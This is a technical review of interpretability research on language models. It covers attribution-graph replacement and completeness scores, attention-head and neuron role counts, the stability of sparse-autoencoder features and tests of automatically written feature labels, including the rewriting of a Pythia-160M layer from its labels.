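*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model from Alibaba, using transcoders with 32,768 latents per layer. The method keeps the 360 strongest latents for each token, and training determines how many come from each layer, instead of a fixed ten. The method used more latents in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct.

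The table compares these averages over 100 prompts with Ameisen and colleagues' scores for a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The last column is calculated from the relation above and is approximate for the averages.

| Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt | Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.9 |
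| 18-layer model, one prompt | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | Cross-layer, JumpReLU | 0.589 | 0.897 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | Cross-layer, ten latents per layer | 0.577 | 0.894 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | Cross-layer TopK | 0.617 | 0.902 | 3.9 |

A completeness score of 0.902 means that the important nodes in the graph get about 90% of their input from nodes an analyst can inspect, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what activates a particular latent. The replacement score is the better measure of how completely the graph explains the model's answer. A replacement score of 0.617 means that 38% of the influence on the answer, traced back to its source, starts at error nodes rather than in the prompt.

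The two cross-layer transcoders with replacement scores near 0.61 reached those scores in different ways. In Qwen, errors supply about half as much of each node's input as in the 18-layer model, but paths are about twice as long. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness across GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its example graph for GPT-2, on the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. So even in this small model, about a fifth of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

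### Ways the scores can overstate an explanation

The scores can rise without any improvement in reconstruction, because they use absolute values. Suppose two latents contribute +3 and −2 to a node and the error contributes +1. The latents supply five sixths of the absolute total, although their net contribution is 1, the same as the error's. Opposing contributions from latents count separately, while opposing parts within an error vector cancel before the edge is measured. Adding active latents can therefore increase their share of the influence. This may be why the JumpReLU transcoder in Zhuo and colleagues' comparison came second on both scores despite having the worst reconstruction of the four they tested. It used 452 latents per token instead of 360 and left 32% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27% for their own method.

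Shorter paths also raise the replacement score. Between the first two rows of the table, completeness differs by only 0.02, but the replacement score rises from 0.37 to 0.61, because a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers and skip the steps between them. This shortcut may hide part of what the model does, as in an example from Ameisen and colleagues. For a prompt about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. In the cross-layer graph, a few Copenhagen latents at layer 1 accounted for the whole effect. If the original model builds up the answer in stages, the cross-layer graph describes its mechanism less accurately despite its higher score.

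Ameisen and colleagues checked the mechanisms directly by changing latents in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. They also made the same small changes in the original model and in its linear version. The resulting changes in the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the agreement got much worse over further layers. One likely cause is that the transcoder's errors stay fixed in the linear version but change with the input in the original model.

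Both scores describe the graph before pruning. For another acronym prompt, the default pruning kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes gave 0.87. Pruning a graph until it is small enough to read therefore lowers its completeness considerably.

A high score also doesn't mean that the latents have accurate descriptions. A "say 'during'" latent should be active on every prompt that Haiku completes with "during", but Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve such prompts and found no latent that was active on all of them. They grouped related latents by hand to make graphs readable, and they note that this probably loses information.

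### The greater-than task on GPT-2 small

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to a task in GPT-2 small that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied. It trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 latents at each of the 12 layers on 100 million tokens of web text. On average, 79 latents were active per token.

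The researchers built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the 16 latents with the strongest effect on each of the ten most likely next tokens. Then they ran about 100 versions of the prompt with other start years and measured how much each latent raised or lowered the score of every possible end year.

Many of the latents were clearly connected to the task, but they behaved differently from the neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had described. Those neurons lower the scores of years before the start year and raise the scores of later ones. The latent with the largest effect on the answer "18" favoured end years above 12, and above 60 most of all, almost regardless of the start year. A second was active only for start years between 6 and 14 and favoured end years from about 10 to 30. A third was active only when the start year was 11.

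Some latents were hard to connect to the task. One favoured small numbers, which is the wrong direction, yet it ranked 14th of 137 by influence. Another favoured even end years after odd start years, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

These latents look like a collection of special cases, whereas the neurons seem to make a more general comparison. Goodfire does not settle which description is closer to what GPT-2 small does. A graph from a single prompt favours latents that suit the year 1711, and combining many prompts might remove some of the odd ones. Measuring each latent's direct effect on the output also ignores how it combines with other latents, and the technique was designed for a transformer's own neurons. Still, two careful methods produced noticeably different descriptions of the same mechanism, or mixture of mechanisms.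 Replacement and completeness scores cannot show which description is right, because they only measure how much influence passes through the latents.

### Attention outside the graph

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph includes the information a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an induction prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out the actual explanation, which is that an induction head attended to the token that had followed the previous "Aunt". Researchers have understood induction heads for years, so on this prompt the newer method explains less than the older ones did.

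A graph can also miss the most important step when that step happens in attention. When asked which year the Second World War ended, Haiku answers "(B)", the option with 1945. The graph traces this answer to a latent that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. With further experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found three latents that seem to mark the correct option and probably direct attention to it, but they describe much of that account as conjecture.

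None of this lowers the two scores, because the frozen attention patterns are part of the edges. A graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still leave every attention pattern unexplained. In GPT-2 small, the indirect object circuit depends on heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name, so a graph of this kind would miss the central step of the model's best-studied behaviour. The scoring prompts also make this gap harder to see, because Zhuo and colleagues dropped every prompt where the next token had already appeared in the prompt. This excludes the cases where the model answers by copying an earlier word.

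## How many heads, neurons and features have a readable role

A circuit or attribution graph explains a model only as far as someone can say what its parts do. Several teams have therefore gone through a model's attention heads, neurons or latents one by one and counted those whose role a person can state. The counts depend heavily on what each team accepted as a role.

### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

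Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, described every head in GPT-2 small by the latents it helps to write:

1. For each layer, they joined the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, 64 per head, and trained an SAE on it.
2. Each latent's direction $d_i$ then splits into 12 pieces, and the length of piece $k$ indicates how much of the latent comes from head $k$. The head's share is

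$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\|d_{i,j}\|_2}.$$

3. For each head, they took the ten latents with the largest share and read the texts that activate them.
4. They counted the head as a candidate for having a single role if all ten latents were closely related.

Only 14 heads passed, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly handle syntax, including single words and pairs of words. Those in layers 4 to 9 handle more abstract material, such as phrases that express reasoning or distances in time, and those in the last layer mainly handle grammar again.

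Kissane and colleagues stress that the method can't prove that a head has only one role. It can also miss single-role heads if the common thread is too abstract to see in ten latents or if the SAE has learned misleading latents. Ten is a small sample of the roughly 2,000 latents per head (24,576 per layer in most layers), so a head could have other jobs that never reach its top ten. One researcher did all the inspecting.

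They checked one verdict without using SAEs. The latents for head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also predicts the random characters that end some web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks, which is good evidence that the head has two roles. The other 129 verdicts are based mostly on reading latents.

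The inspection also found a difference between GPT-2 small's two induction heads in layer 5, which had looked identical. Nobody knew why the model had both. Their latents suggested that head 5.1 performs induction only when a sequence of at least two tokens repeats, while head 5.5 does so after one. To test this, Kissane and colleagues took real passages with longer repeats and replaced one of the repeated tokens, so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

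Latents also helped explain part of the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues knew that the early heads signal where the repeated name first occurred, but not in what form. The latents suggested that the signal depends on whether the name first came before or after "and", as in "John and Mary". To test this, the team replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had new names and extra filler text but the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

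Like the attribution graphs, these SAEs leave the attention patterns unexplained, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge.

### Labelling heads from their weights

Running a model on text can reveal only the roles that the text happens to bring out. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoided this by working from the weights alone. If $W_{VO}$ is the combined matrix that turns what a head attends to into what it writes, $E$ holds the vectors for input tokens and $U$ those for output tokens, then

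$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head raises the score of $t$ when it attends to $s$. In a head that maps countries to capitals, for example, the row for "France" should have a high value in the column for "Paris".

Elhelo and Geva collected pairs for 20 such relations. For most relations in GPT-2 and Pythia, they counted a pair as present if $t$ was among the ten highest entries in row $s$, and counted the head as performing the relation if at least 15% of the pairs were present. They chose 15% after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. A head that meets this threshold is unlikely to do so by chance, but it could still miss most countries.

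The labels predict behaviour fairly well. In Llama 3.1 8B, when each head could attend only to the word in question, the scores from the weights correlated with what the heads wrote at 0.71 to 0.95 for the great majority of relations. With normal attention to the surrounding text, the correlation for one relation, mapping a word to its last letter, fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Some of the drops were larger in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Removing the heads labelled with a relation also did much more damage to the model's answers to questions that depend on that relation than removing other heads did.

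Elhelo and Geva also looked for roles outside their list of 20 relations. For each head, they found the tokens whose vectors $W_{VO}$ stretches most, listed the strongest mappings for those tokens, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe any pattern. This labelled 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, and 60–96% of those in the middle and upper layers, so the share in the lower layers must be smaller. The method describes a head by what it does to the vectors of single tokens, so it may miss roles in those layers that are not mappings from one word to another.

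The label also depends on which mappings GPT-4o is shown. In GPT-2 XL, the lists it was shown had an average overlap of 0.01 with lists of the largest entries in $M$, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Elhelo and Geva argue that the largest entries are misleading because they favour tokens with long vectors. This is reasonable, but it means that the description covers a selected part of the head's behaviour.

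The 62% is compatible with the finding that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several jobs. A head counts towards the 62% if it has any pattern that GPT-4o can describe, even if it also does much else. Elhelo and Geva found that each head tends to implement more relations in smaller models, so a single label probably describes less of what a head does in GPT-2 small than in a larger model.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

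There are too many neurons to inspect by hand with the same care. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) instead counted the neurons that appear again when the model is retrained from different random weights. They expected these neurons to be more likely to have one clear meaning, so the count would roughly indicate how many neurons are meaningful on their own. OpenAI published only one version of each GPT-2 model, so they used replicas that another group had trained from five random starts.

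They recorded each neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and found its best match in each of the other four models, measured by correlation. Some correlation arises by chance, so they subtracted the best match in a randomly rotated copy of the other model's layers. For neuron $i$, the excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{i,j} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{i,j}\Big),$$

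where $m$ runs over the other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a rotated one. They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5, and they concede that no principle fixes the threshold.

In the replica of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M (about 460 neurons) and 4.16% in the replica of GPT-2 small (about 1,530). The paper does not establish why GPT-2 small had so many more, though one possibility is that the share falls as models grow.

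The universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. Many, mostly in the first two layers, activate on a particular word or word fragment. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical category or a topic, such as places in Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, GPT-2 medium has a universal neuron that activates on that letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers raise or lower the scores of a recognisable set of output tokens, such as years. Many neurons are near-duplicates, however, so there are fewer distinct roles than neurons.

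Neurons that aren't universal may still do something intelligible. Two training runs could learn the same features but spread them over their neurons in different combinations, so few individual neurons would match. Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

One universal neuron in GPT-2 medium has a role that cannot be found from the texts that activate it. It has some of the largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect on the scores of output tokens varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at a high value, the final layer normalisation divided the residual stream by a much larger number. This moved the scores closer together and made the model less certain, but hardly changed the rank of the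 correct token. The mechanism is probably more complicated than this, because a higher activation sometimes made the model more certain.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed up on the GPT-2 small replicas, using 5 million tokens and snapshots from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% at the first snapshot to 5.7% at the last, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one snapshot were still universal at the next. That share depends on the threshold used, and at the last snapshot it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

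Nandan and colleagues then set groups of neurons to zero. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while they report that zeroing all the others changed them very little. Read literally, this means that GPT-2 small barely uses about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the model could not identify indirect objects at all without its later MLP layers. But Nandan and colleagues also describe the non-universal neurons as a control group. If they zeroed only as many of these as there were universal ones, the result would be plausible but much less striking. It would show that a universal neuron matters more than an average one, and Gurnee and colleagues' finding that universal neurons have unusually large weights already suggests this.

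### Latents that people can describe

Latents score much higher than neurons or heads. Two of Kissane and colleagues' team rated 30 random latents from the attention SAE at each layer of GPT-2 small, looking for a clear pattern in the 20 texts that activated each latent most strongly and in a sample of weaker examples. They judged 80% interpretable on average, with 97% at layer 0, 60% at layer 8 and 63% at layer 11. With only 30 latents per layer, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%. The ratings exclude latents that never activated on 100,000 inputs.

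Even when 80% of latents are readable, most tokens can be only partly explained, because many latents are active at once. At layer 8, about 20 are active on each token. If readable and unreadable latents are active equally often, about eight of those 20 are unreadable on a typical token. Even if 80% of that layer's latents were readable, only about 1% of tokens would have 20 active latents that were all readable. The SAE's error is also unexplained. At layer 8, the loss recovered was 76%, compared with zeroing that layer's attention output.

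The ratings also depend mainly on which texts activate a latent. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that such a label gives no account of what changes in the model when the latent is active. They looked for that in the weights. If $w_i$ is the direction a latent's encoder reads and $d_i$ the direction its decoder writes, then

$$s^{\text{in}}_i = E\,w_i, \qquad s^{\text{out}}_i = U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

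give one score per token in the vocabulary, where LN is the model's final layer normalisation. A high entry in $s^{\text{in}}_i$ means that the token tends to activate the latent. A high entry in $s^{\text{out}}_i$ means that the latent makes the model more likely to produce that token.

A latent counted as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar to one another in spelling and in the model's representation of their meaning, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. By the output scores, 24% of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The cut-offs were the medians of the three measures at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so no more than half the latents at that layer could pass. The 24% is therefore better for comparing layers than as an absolute share.

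The latents that passed the test had the predicted effect. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng removed one of these latents at a time from a text that strongly activated it. For comparison, they removed a latent that had failed the test but wrote a vector of the same length at the same token. Removing the semantic latent changed the score of its top token more in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8–7.1 depending on the layer, compared with 0.02–0.13 for the other latent.

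Latents that fail can still matter, since a latent can also change which tokens the next layer's heads attend to. A label such as "texts about refrigeration" could be accurate and still omit that effect. The results also depended on the model's design. Llama 3.1 8B uses different vectors for input and output tokens, and its early latents mostly recognised inputs while its late ones mostly promoted outputs. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for both, the two kinds of score gave similar results. GPT-2 also shares its vectors and Pythia does not, so they may differ in the same way, but Liu and Deng tested neither.

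### Dictionaries that change from run to run

A count of readable latents would mean more if every SAE trained on the same activations found the same ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, identical except for the random seed. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, defined as a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Between two random dictionaries of this size in 768 dimensions, the best similarity would average only about 0.14, so chance doesn't explain these matches.

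On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. Other studies report less agreement. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a match rate of about 30% that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found for large SAEs. Its own rate was 93.3%, but for a dictionary of 15 latents trained on a 7-billion-parameter model. Agreement thus depends strongly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Any share of readable latents applies only to one particular dictionary, because the model has no fixed number of latents.

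Individual unstable latents in GPT-2 have less effect than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents from the reconstruction, including four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The automatic descriptions of unstable latents were also more superficial, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

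This does not contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the latents whose removal hurt GPT-2 small most were the least likely to recur. That finding concerned the 50 highest-ranked latents, which random samples from a dictionary of 16,384 would mostly miss.

Individual unstable latents do not recur across runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space they span is nearly the same in every run, so they are not simply noise. A set of unstable latents also spans fewer dimensions than a set of stable ones. This can happen if some of a model's activations fill a plane evenly, with no preferred directions. Several different sets of directions will then reconstruct those activations equally well, and each run will learn its own set. Naming the latents in that plane would describe the directions a particular run learned as much as it would describe the model.

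In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested to what extent training on more data settles the choice. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. The table gives their results for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

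| SAE | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Agree, with both similarities at least 0.5 | Agree, with both similarities at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 73.9% | 29.8% | 23.5% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 78.1% | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 79.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 47.2% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 64.9% | 28.8% | 8.4% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 69.4% | 38.1% | 14.9% |

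Reconstruction quality levelled off much sooner. In Gemma 2 2B, the 50-million-token SAEs recovered on average only 0.2 percentage points less loss than the references, although fewer than half of their latents matched at the 0.7 level. A loose match can pair latents with different meanings. In one Gemma pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the automatic description of one latent mentioned cancer and medical research, and the other's mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

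The Pythia figures compare different amounts of data, and two SAEs with different seeds might agree even less. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print for Gemma, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. Shared starting weights can make SAEs look more reproducible than they are. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that shared weights account for the apparent stability of an earlier design, the archetypal SAE.

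Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, SAEs trained on different amounts of it will learn the same latents, provided that a single best dictionary exists and training finds it. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that no single best dictionary exists for the unstable part. Stopping training too early also makes dictionaries less similar. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstruction seemed to have converged, while the similarity between their dictionaries was within 1.5% of the similarity between random directions. Longer training increased the similarity.

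Changes to the training method can make dictionaries more stable. *Aligned Training* attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to learn different directions. Its method raised agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these SAEs explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. That training also moved some latents towards directions that rarely reappear, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

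## Running the model on written explanations

Replacing a component's activations with predictions made from its written label is a stricter test than reading the texts that activate it. A reader who has never seen the activations uses the label to predict where the component will be active in other text, and how strongly. Researchers then run the model on these predictions. If the model still predicts text about as well as before, the label contains what the later layers need from that component. OpenAI tried the prediction step on GPT-2 in 2023, and EleutherAI ran the whole test on part of Pythia-160M in 2025.

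### Simulating a neuron from its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Each neuron went through three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages together with the neuron's activations on them and wrote a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then had only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages. This step is called simulation.
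3. The team compared the predictions $s$ with the real activations $a$ and scored the explanation by their correlation,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}.$$

OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when a larger model wrote the explanations or when GPT-4 revised them using counterexamples, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than human-written ones.

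A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions, even after the best possible rescaling, account for only 64% of the variance in the neuron's activations. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator whose predictions are always ten times too large gets the same score as an accurate one, although its predictions would wreck the model if they replaced the real activations.

The choice of passages also favours the explanation, because the usual sample mixes random passages with the ones that activate the component most strongly. EleutherAI gave the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every case where the latent is active, but low precision because it also covers every other "stop". If the sample contains few of those other cases, the mistake barely lowers the label's score. *Beyond Top Activations*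 (2025) makes the same criticism of most evaluations of neuron labels, which check only the strongest activations.

As with latents, these labels describe when a neuron is active, not what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops and could be either preparing a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL against both the neurons' activity and their effects. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

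### Cheaper tests of a label

Simulation is slow because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scoring model reads a label and several passages and picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scoring model decides whether those tokens activate the latent. The table gives the paper's cost estimates with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, and the rank correlation of each test with people's ratings of 81 explanations.

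| Test | What the scoring model predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens activate it | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | How strongly each token activates it | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |

Scores from the two tests that need less compute match human judgments about as well as simulation scores do, or better, but the tests are easier to pass. A label can pass detection without identifying the right token, and can pass either test without predicting the strength of the activation. About half of the test passages are positive examples, but an SAE latent is active on perhaps one token in a thousand. The negative examples are random passages, so they seldom include near misses such as "stop" without "don't". When EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences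 to fit each of 300 labels for GPT-2 latents, none of the sentences activated the latent for a significant fraction of the labels, though some of these failures may be due to the model that wrote the sentences.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, scored latents without labelling them. In their intruder test, a person or language model sees five short passages, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and tries to pick out the one that does not. Random guessing would score 20%. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, and averaged 65%. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

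The intruder test shows that a latent has a pattern people can recognise, but not that anyone could describe the pattern well enough to predict the latent's activations. A variant of the test suggests how much a description may leave out. All five passages activated the same latent, but one came from a different range of strengths. When that passage was among the weakest activations and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. If most latents stood for a single property that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike and the score would stay near the 20% expected from guessing.

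*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline are the main source of variance in automatic interpretability scores.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A score for labels is also hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained network would get. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, compares trained Pythia models with three versions that have no learned computation. The first was Pythia's published checkpoint from before training began. The second replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third did the same but kept the trained tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared.

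Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model overlapped with those for the random models, while the control's scores were close to chance.

A random transformer can produce latents that are easy to label because it still gives each word a consistent vector. An SAE can then learn a latent that is active on one particular word, and the label "the word X" will pass a fuzzing test. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the measure is the entropy

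$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

which is 0 for a latent that is active on one token only and 2.1 for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained models the entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. The trained models therefore did contain something that the random ones lacked, but the label scores did not detect it.

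Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs capture learned computation, not that SAEs fail to capture it. Two earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random networks, one using label scores on one-layer transformers and the other using SAEs on models that play chess. The first is compatible with the Pythia results, because the randomised versions of Pythia-70M also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed only as the models grew. Label scores are thus probably more informative for the smallest Pythia models than for Pythia-6.9B. Heap and colleagues suggest that the chess result may differ because useful concepts in language are rare in any given text, which may not be true of concepts in board positions.

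### Rewriting a layer of Pythia-160M

Running the model on the labels avoids much of this difficulty, because a label that is easy to pass on a quiz but omits what the model needs will raise the loss. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on the MLP of Pythia-160M's sixth layer. They first trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token, on 8 billion tokens of the Pile. It had an extra linear path from input to output, called a skip connection:

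$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

The skip connection made the transcoder more accurate without lowering the scores of its labels. But the skip connection has no written explanation, so even perfect labels would leave that part of the layer described only by numbers.

After an automatic pipeline had written a one-sentence label for each latent, the experiment ran as follows:

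1. Take a passage from the Pile and mark its last token.
2. For each of the 32,768 latents, give Llama 3 8B the label and the passage, and ask how strongly the marked token fits the label on a scale from 0 to 9.
3. Average the possible answers, weighted by the probability Llama gives to each.
4. Adjust these predictions so that, for each latent, they have the same distribution as its real activations.
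5. Keep the 32 largest values, pass them through the transcoder's decoder, and let the rest of Pythia finish.

Over 10,000 passages this took about 327 million predictions. The fourth step, quantile normalisation, was essential because Llama predicted high activations far too often. It ranks all the predictions for a latent and replaces each with the real activation of the same rank. A typical latent is active on one token in 1,024, so only about the top ten of its 10,000 predictions stay above zero.

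Pythia-160M's loss on these passages was 3.19. Inserting the transcoder with its real activations raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data. When every latent was simulated from its label, the loss matched a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data, and setting the layer's output to zero gave a similar result. The labels therefore recovered almost none of the loss difference between using the transcoder's real activations and zeroing the layer. The percentages are rough because the loss of successive checkpoints on the 10,000 passages did not fall steadily.

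When Paulo and Belrose simulated only the latents with the best detection scores and kept real activations for the rest, the loss was at best slightly lower than when they zeroed the same share of latents. Simulating a random selection was worse than zeroing the MLP. Without the fourth step, simulating even 20% of the latents reduced the model's performance, and simulating all of them left it about as good as a model that had barely begun training.

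They then repeated the procedure on 1,000 passages with an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer, and the labels again did about as well as zeros. The SAE started from a worse baseline, since inserting it with real activations already reduced Pythia's performance to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data.

Replacing activations with zero is also a weak baseline. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that replacing them with their average is harder to beat, because the average already contains whatever is common to most tokens.

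### Why false positives do so much damage

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to labels that are not specific enough. Specificity is the share of inactive cases that a test correctly calls inactive. At 99% specificity, a predictor would still wrongly activate 1% of the 32,736 latents that should be off, or 327 false latents beside 32 real ones. Their labels had about 80% specificity, which means around 6,500 false latents per token. On a balanced quiz with 100 positive and 100 negative passages, the same labels would be wrong on only about 20 of the negatives.

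Keeping only the 32 largest predictions does not solve the problem. Suppose that each active latent adds a vector of length one and that these vectors are all perpendicular. The layer's true output then has a squared length of 32, which is also the squared error of replacing it with zeros. If $c$ of the 32 latents that survive are correct, the prediction misses $32-c$ real vectors and adds $32-c$ false ones, so its squared error is

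$$2\,(32-c).$$

The squared error is smaller than 32, the error from predicting all zeros, only if more than half of the chosen latents are correct. If the simulator ranked the 359 candidates from the 99% example at random, about three of the 32 it kept would be correct and the squared error would be 58, nearly twice that of zeros. Llama's ranking was presumably better than random, and squared error is not the same as loss, but the calculation shows how partly accurate labels can do worse than no labels.

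Quantile normalisation removes most false positives by setting nearly all predictions to zero, but it also removes some correct predictions. It needs enough data, because ten non-zero values per latent give a poor estimate of a distribution, and with 1,000 passages there would be only one. When Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the real activations on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than with zeros. But this matching uses information about the test passages that the labels do not contain, so the result only indicates what a larger sample might achieve.

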